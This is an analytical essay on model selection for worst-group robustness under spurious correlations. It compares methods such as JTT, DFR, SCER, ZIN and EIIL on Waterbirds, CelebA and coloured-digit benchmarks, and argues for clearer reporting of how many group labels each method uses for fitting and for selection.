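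TAB has no hyperparameters of its own, but the developer must still choose a learning rate, a weight decay and a stopping time for the final network. The weight decay and stopping time matter because TAB repeats examples, which is a form of reweighting, and reweighting depends heavily on both.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that TAB achieves better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods without group labels, with little loss of average accuracy. They assume group labels are available only for testing, but in analyzing the method they also used them to measure how many examples that break the spurious correlation ended up in the smaller clusters on Waterbirds and CelebA. A developer with a new dataset could run TAB without this check but would not know whether the smaller clusters contained those examples.

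They also propose averaging a method's worst-group accuracy (WGA) over the hyperparameter settings tried, as a measure for developers who cannot run a hyperparameter search. This average estimates the WGA a developer would get by training with one randomly chosen setting. A method with a few excellent settings and many poor ones would do well under worst-group selection but badly on this measure.

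A method published without a search over its settings can still be sensitive to them. MaskTune's published results involve no validation procedure, but when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained it on Waterbirds with several settings, the model with the highest average validation accuracy did no better on the worst group than a comparable ERM model.

### Groups missing from the validation set

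All the selection rules above, including worst-group selection with real labels, need some examples of the failing group. Tsirigotis and colleagues built a benchmark whose training and validation sets contain none. The images show a robot arm holding a coloured object, and the task is to name the object's shape. In those two sets, each shape appears in only some of the colours, while the test set contains every combination.

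With three colours per shape, half of the test images show shape-colour combinations seen in training. ERM scored 47.7%, JTT 48.9% and group DRO 46.0%, about what a model would get by classifying those images correctly and the rest incorrectly. Group labels could not help with model selection because the validation set had no images from the groups missing from training.

uLA scored 80.5%. Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute this improvement to self-supervised pretraining, because their biased model did not recover the colours well on this task. The gain came from producing better candidates, which no way of ranking the old ones could have done.

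## Whether validation group labels count as supervision

JTT trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues tuned it with 1,199 of them on Waterbirds and 19,867 on CelebA. Researchers disagree about whether such a method uses group supervision, partly because "supervision" can mean either only the labels used to fit a model's parameters or any labels that affect which model the developer chooses. They also disagree about which problem these methods should solve.

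### The case for a small labelled set

Liu and colleagues state in their abstract that JTT needs group labels on a small validation set, and in their title they claim only that it works without *training* group information. They are less careful in the heading "Robustness without group information", since the methods they discuss there may still use validation group labels.

The argument for labelling groups only in the validation set is that it costs less. This argument suits a dataset like CivilComments, where developers already suspect that mentions of demographic groups matter. The main expense is therefore labelling the comments, and the official validation set has only about a sixth as many comments as the training set.

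"Just Train Twice" (JTT) describes it as surprising that so little group information is enough for high worst-group accuracy, but concludes that JTT, LfF and CVaR DRO all still need it. Someone must suspect the spurious correlation before they can label the groups, so the paper leaves open whether a method could succeed with badly defined groups or none.

### The objection from unknown biases

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call group labels "privileged information" whether a developer uses them for training or for validation. In their view, methods that train without group labels are meant for datasets with unknown biases, so the important test is how well these methods do when nobody can compute worst-group accuracy.

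They also explain why many of these methods should fail that test. If some hyperparameter setting makes a method behave like ERM, that setting will probably have the highest average accuracy on a biased validation set. JTT, for example, behaves like ERM when its upweighting factor is 1. Including this setting in the search helps keep JTT from doing worse than ERM when models are selected by worst-group accuracy, but selecting by average accuracy can return the kind of model that JTT was supposed to improve on.

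Tsirigotis and colleagues count validation group labels as supervision. Their term "bias-supervision" covers knowledge of the attribute in either training or validation, and they list JTT and LfF among the methods that need it in validation. They argue that a robust training method should come with its own way of selecting models without group labels. They also point out that annotators may be biased and that privacy concerns may make sensitive labels unavailable, problems that remain even if a method needs fewer labels.

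This objection defeats any claim that JTT, as published, can handle an unknown bias, but Liu and colleagues did not claim that. The weakness in their argument is that a developer who has labelled the validation set could also train on it, and methods that did so had higher WGA on both image datasets. JTT makes most sense for a developer who can measure WGA but cannot train on the labelled examples. For example, a hospital might keep its patient records private and return only each model's accuracy on each group.

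### The same selection rule for every method

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, take a third position by using group labels to select models for every method, including those designed to work without group labels. They consider this the fair way to compare. Their own method, SCER, also trains with group labels. It is group DRO with an added penalty that discourages the last layer from relying on features that differ between groups of the same class.

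It makes sense to use the same selection rule for every method when comparing training methods. If one method's model were selected by worst-group accuracy and another's by average accuracy, a difference in test WGA could come from either the training or the selection. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, selecting JTT by worst-group accuracy and ERM by average accuracy would have made JTT look far better, although the two were nearly equal when both were selected by worst-group accuracy.

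But this control only measures how good the candidates are when someone can identify the best ones. A developer without group labels can't use it to choose a method, because some methods lose much more worst-group accuracy than others when the labels are missing. In the same experiments, JTT trailed ERM when both were selected by average accuracy.

The validation set can also contain information that the training set lacks. In one of Park and colleagues' experiments on coloured digits, the training set had no examples of one of the four groups. They describe the validation data for these digits as balanced. If they used that validation set here too, worst-group selection relied on labelled examples of the missing group. In this experiment, SCER reached a worst-group accuracy of 59.6%, compared with 44.1% for group DRO and 9.7% for ERM. Tsirigotis and colleagues' robot-arm benchmark is stricter,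 because its validation set lacks the same groups as its training set.

Park and colleagues' main comparison also does not use a single selection rule for all methods. They took every baseline score for Waterbirds and CelebA from three earlier papers. The ERM and group DRO scores average 65.6% and 78.6% over the four standard datasets, the same as in Yang and colleagues' comparison with group labels in both sets, which selected models on the test set. If Park and colleagues selected SCER on the validation set, as their description suggests, these baselines had an advantage, which makes SCER's lead over them more convincing.

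### Counting the information

One argument for ignoring validation labels is that selection makes use of very little of the information in them. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 hyperparameter settings for up to 360 epochs on Waterbirds, which gives at most 18,000 candidates with one checkpoint per epoch. The only output of selection is the identity of the winning candidate. Measured in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, this conveys at most

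$$\log_2 18{,}000 \approx 14.1 \text{ bits}.$$

The labels themselves contain far more information. Each bird type in the official validation set is split evenly between the backgrounds, so each background label adds about one bit beyond the class label, or nearly 1,200 bits in total. Fitting a last layer with 2,048 weights, as DFR does, can use much more of this information than choosing among finished models.

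The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that the labels are unimportant. Average-accuracy selection chooses from the same 18,000 candidates, so it can also convey up to 14.1 bits, using only class labels. Yet for JTT on Waterbirds, the models selected by average accuracy and by worst-group accuracy differed by 24 points of WGA. Both rules have the same limit on bits, so the difference comes from selecting with information about the worst group rather than the average.

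A few bits can make a large difference because training has already produced the candidate models, and the labels only help choose among them. Suppose only 18 of the 18,000 candidates have high WGA. A random choice would pick one of them one time in a thousand, and narrowing the list to those 18 takes $\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10 bits. Choosing between the two JTT models that the two rules selected takes only one bit.

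The calculation also leaves out the choice of attribute. Someone had to decide that backgrounds mattered before anyone could label them, and picking the background from a list of 1,000 possible attributes would take about 10 more bits. Without that information, a developer might label all 1,199 images for an irrelevant attribute.

The count helps explain why selection overfits the validation labels less than fitting a last layer to them does, but it doesn't show whether the developer needed the labels.

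### Two worlds with the same data

Group labels can also be necessary for a more basic reason. Suppose each photograph in a set of bird photographs has a class label of "water" or "land". The type of bird matches the class in 90% of the photographs, and so does the background. Within each class the two kinds of mismatch are independent, so both features match in 81% of photographs, only the bird in 9%, only the background in 9%, and neither in 1%.

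These data could come from either of two worlds. In the bird-type world, the class is meant to record the type of bird, 10% of the labels are wrong, and the background is spurious. In the habitat world, the class is meant to record the habitat, 10% of the labels are again wrong, and the type of bird is spurious. The photographs and class labels are the same in both worlds, but the groups combine the class with the background in the bird-type world and with the type of bird in the habitat world.

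| Candidate | Overall accuracy in both worlds | WGA in the bird-type world | WGA in the habitat world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the bird | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Uses only the background | 90% | 0% | 90% |

A selection rule that uses only inputs and classes has the same data in both worlds, so it must make the same choice. Whichever of these candidates it picks has a WGA of 0% in one of the worlds. Worst-class selection doesn't help, because both candidates score 90% on each class.

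Combining the two features doesn't solve the problem either. Since they are interchangeable in the data, the best compromise treats them alike and answers at random when they disagree. Suppose it gives the opposite answer with probability $e$ when they agree. In either world, its accuracy is then

$$0.45 + 0.1e \quad \text{on groups where the spurious feature mismatches the class,}$$
$$0.95 - 0.9e \quad \text{on groups where it matches.}$$

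The lower of the two is highest at $e = 0.5$, where both equal 50%. So no method that uses only inputs and classes can guarantee a WGA above 50% in both worlds, and random guessing achieves 50%.

Group labels make the choice easy. In the bird-type world, annotators label the backgrounds, and worst-group selection picks the candidate that uses only the bird. In the habitat world, they label the birds, and it picks the other candidate. Both features are visible in every photograph, so the only new information is which feature to label, which in this example is a single bit.

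### A general proof and a test on coloured digits

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove a general version of this result for environments, which are parts of a dataset collected under different conditions, such as different places or years. They define invariant features as the direct causes of the class, because their relation to the class stays the same when other things change. They show that for any distribution of inputs and classes pooled from several environments, another causal process would produce the same distribution with different invariant features, at least one of which was spurious in the original process.

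Their theorem is about environment labels, but the reasoning extends to model selection without group labels. A validation set drawn from the same distribution as the training set only provides more examples of inputs and their classes. The theorem does not imply that both processes are equally plausible. Anyone who knows what Waterbirds is for can tell that a classifier should use the bird rather than the background, but that knowledge comes from outside the data.

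Lin and colleagues tested the problem on two versions of a dataset of coloured handwritten digits. In both training sets, the digit's shape matches the class in 75% of images and its colour in 85%. In CMNIST, shape is the invariant feature, and colour matches the class in 80% of images in one environment and 90% in the other. In MCOLOR, colour is invariant, and shape matches the class in 80% and 70%. In both test sets, the spurious feature matches the class in only 10% of images.

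They compared ERM and LfF with two methods from research on environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment, and they gave it the true environment labels. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) uses a biased model to guess the environments instead. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Environment labels | CMNIST | MCOLOR |
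|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Every method without environment labels failed on one of the datasets. Training accuracy did not predict these failures. LfF had nearly the same training accuracy on CMNIST (76.7%) and MCOLOR (76.6%), but its test accuracies on the two differed by 53 points.

### What label-free methods assume

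Label-free methods can still succeed if they assume something that rules out one of the two worlds. EIIL in effect assumes that the feature a biased model relies on is spurious. This is correct on CMNIST, because colour is both spurious and the better predictor in training. On MCOLOR, the invariant feature is the better predictor, so EIIL wrongly discards it.

Lin and colleagues' simulations show the same dependence. They generated data in six settings, varying how well the core and spurious features predicted the class, and measured accuracy in the worst of four test environments. EIIL beat ERM in five settings. In the sixth, EIIL scored 16.8% and ERM scored 57.3%. This was the only setting where the core feature was clearly a better predictor than the spurious feature, at 90% compared with an average of 85%.

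JTT and LfF make much the same assumption about the first or biased network, as Lin and colleagues point out. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* states it formally for neural classification trees. Suppose the first network's prediction matches the attribute with probability $1-\epsilon$, and the attribute matches the class in a share $\rho$ of the data. The minority's share of the misclassified examples is then

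$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

For Waterbirds, with $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, this is 72%. It drops to 17% if $\epsilon = 0.2$, and to 5% if $\epsilon = 0.5$, which is no better than picking examples at random. Waterbirds and CelebA suit this assumption because ordinary networks readily learn their spurious features. A high score on them is therefore weaker evidence that a method will work on a new dataset, where the easily learned feature might be the right one.

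A validation set with a different mix of groups from the training set can also reveal the spurious feature. Suppose that in the bird-type world the background matched the class in only half of the validation photographs. The candidate that uses only the background would drop to 50% overall accuracy, and average-accuracy selection would reject it. In Lin and colleagues' terms, the training and validation sets are then two environments, and the developer knows which one each example came from. The official Waterbirds validation set is an example because its backgrounds are balanced. Liu and colleagues recognise this when they say that existing methods generally need either validation group labels or a validation set balanced by group.

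Lin and colleagues' own solution uses additional information $Z$ about each example, such as when or where someone took a photograph. A function $\rho(Z)$ divides the examples into $K$ inferred environments. Their method, ZIN, trains a feature extractor $\Phi$ and a classifier $\omega$ on

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\; \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\; R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ R_k(\omega,\Phi) - R_k(\omega_k,\Phi) \Big],$$

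where $R$ is the average loss and $R_k$ is the contribution of environment $k$. Each $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted to environment $k$ alone. If it does better there than the shared classifier, the features have a different relation to the class in that environment, and the penalty in brackets grows. The method looks for the division of the data that makes this penalty largest, then for features that keep it small.

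ZIN can identify the invariant features only if $Z$ meets two conditions. First, once the invariant features are known, no division of the examples based on $Z$ must help predict the class. Second, for every spurious feature, some division based on $Z$ must change how that feature relates to the class. Lin and colleagues prove that dividing examples freely by their inputs and classes breaks the first condition, and they note that EIIL divides them this way.

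The additional information can require a lot of labelling. In an experiment on CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling, and gender was the spurious attribute. ZIN had no gender labels but used up to seven other annotated attributes, including youth, eyeglasses and high cheekbones. Its worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one attribute, the same as ERM's, and rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, with environments based on gender, reached 75.0%. For a developer starting from unlabelled photographs, labelling gender would have been less work than labelling several other attributes. High cheekbones is also a doubtful choice, because smiling lifts the cheeks, and Lin and colleagues warn against using information that is an effect of the class.

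### What a results table should state

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* classes JTT as validation-group-supervised and lists training and validation group labels in separate columns of its main table. This is clearer than calling JTT unsupervised.

Other tables are harder to interpret. Park and colleagues list CVaR DRO among the methods with known training attributes, although CVaR DRO doesn't use them. They list ERM as having no group labels in training or validation, although their protocol selects the ERM checkpoint by worst-group accuracy. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* puts EIIL in the same class as JTT, but Park and colleagues use EIIL in an experiment "without explicit bias labels". Both descriptions can be right if one covers model selection and the other covers only training. For that experiment, Park and colleagues list 50,000 training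 images, 10,000 test images and no validation images, so it is unclear how they chose the checkpoint.

A yes-or-no column for validation labels is also too coarse, because it doesn't distinguish DFR from JTT or show the mix of groups in the validation set. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* uses coloured digits in five classes. Colour matches the class in 99.5% of the 54,000 training images but is unrelated to it in the 6,000 validation images, so about 270 training images and 4,800 validation images have a mismatched colour. Selecting a model on such a set benefits from group information, even if the table correctly reports that the method used no group labels.

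Separating methods by supervision can hide comparisons that would help a developer decide how many images to label. To keep the comparison fair, Park and colleagues omit most methods that don't use group labels throughout, including DFR, from their main tables. Their appendix reports a WGA on Waterbirds of 91.0% for DFR and 91.2% for SCER. DFR needs group labels for 1,199 images, while SCER needs them for nearly 6,000.

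A fair table would give the number of group labels used for fitting and for selection, along with the selection rule. For CelebA, some of the results already discussed would look like this:

| Method | Group labels for fitting | Group labels for selection | Selection rule | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 0 | 19,867 | Worst group | 81.1 |
| JTT | 0 | 0 | Average accuracy | 40.6 |
| DFR | 19,867 | Half of the same labels | Worst group | 88.3 |
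| uLA | 0 | 0 | Biased model's predictions | 86.5 |

JTT needs two rows because its two scores apply to developers in different situations. ERM should also have a row for each selection rule, so that readers can see how much of a method's lead comes from its training.

The caption or text should also give:

- the size of the smallest validation group, and whether the validation set has the same mix of groups as the training set;
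- whether average validation accuracy is a plain average or reweighted to the training mix;
- the number of hyperparameter settings and checkpoints tried for each method;
- which scores come from other papers, and how those papers selected their models.

Researchers should say where their default settings came from, too, since an earlier search may have used group labels to find them.
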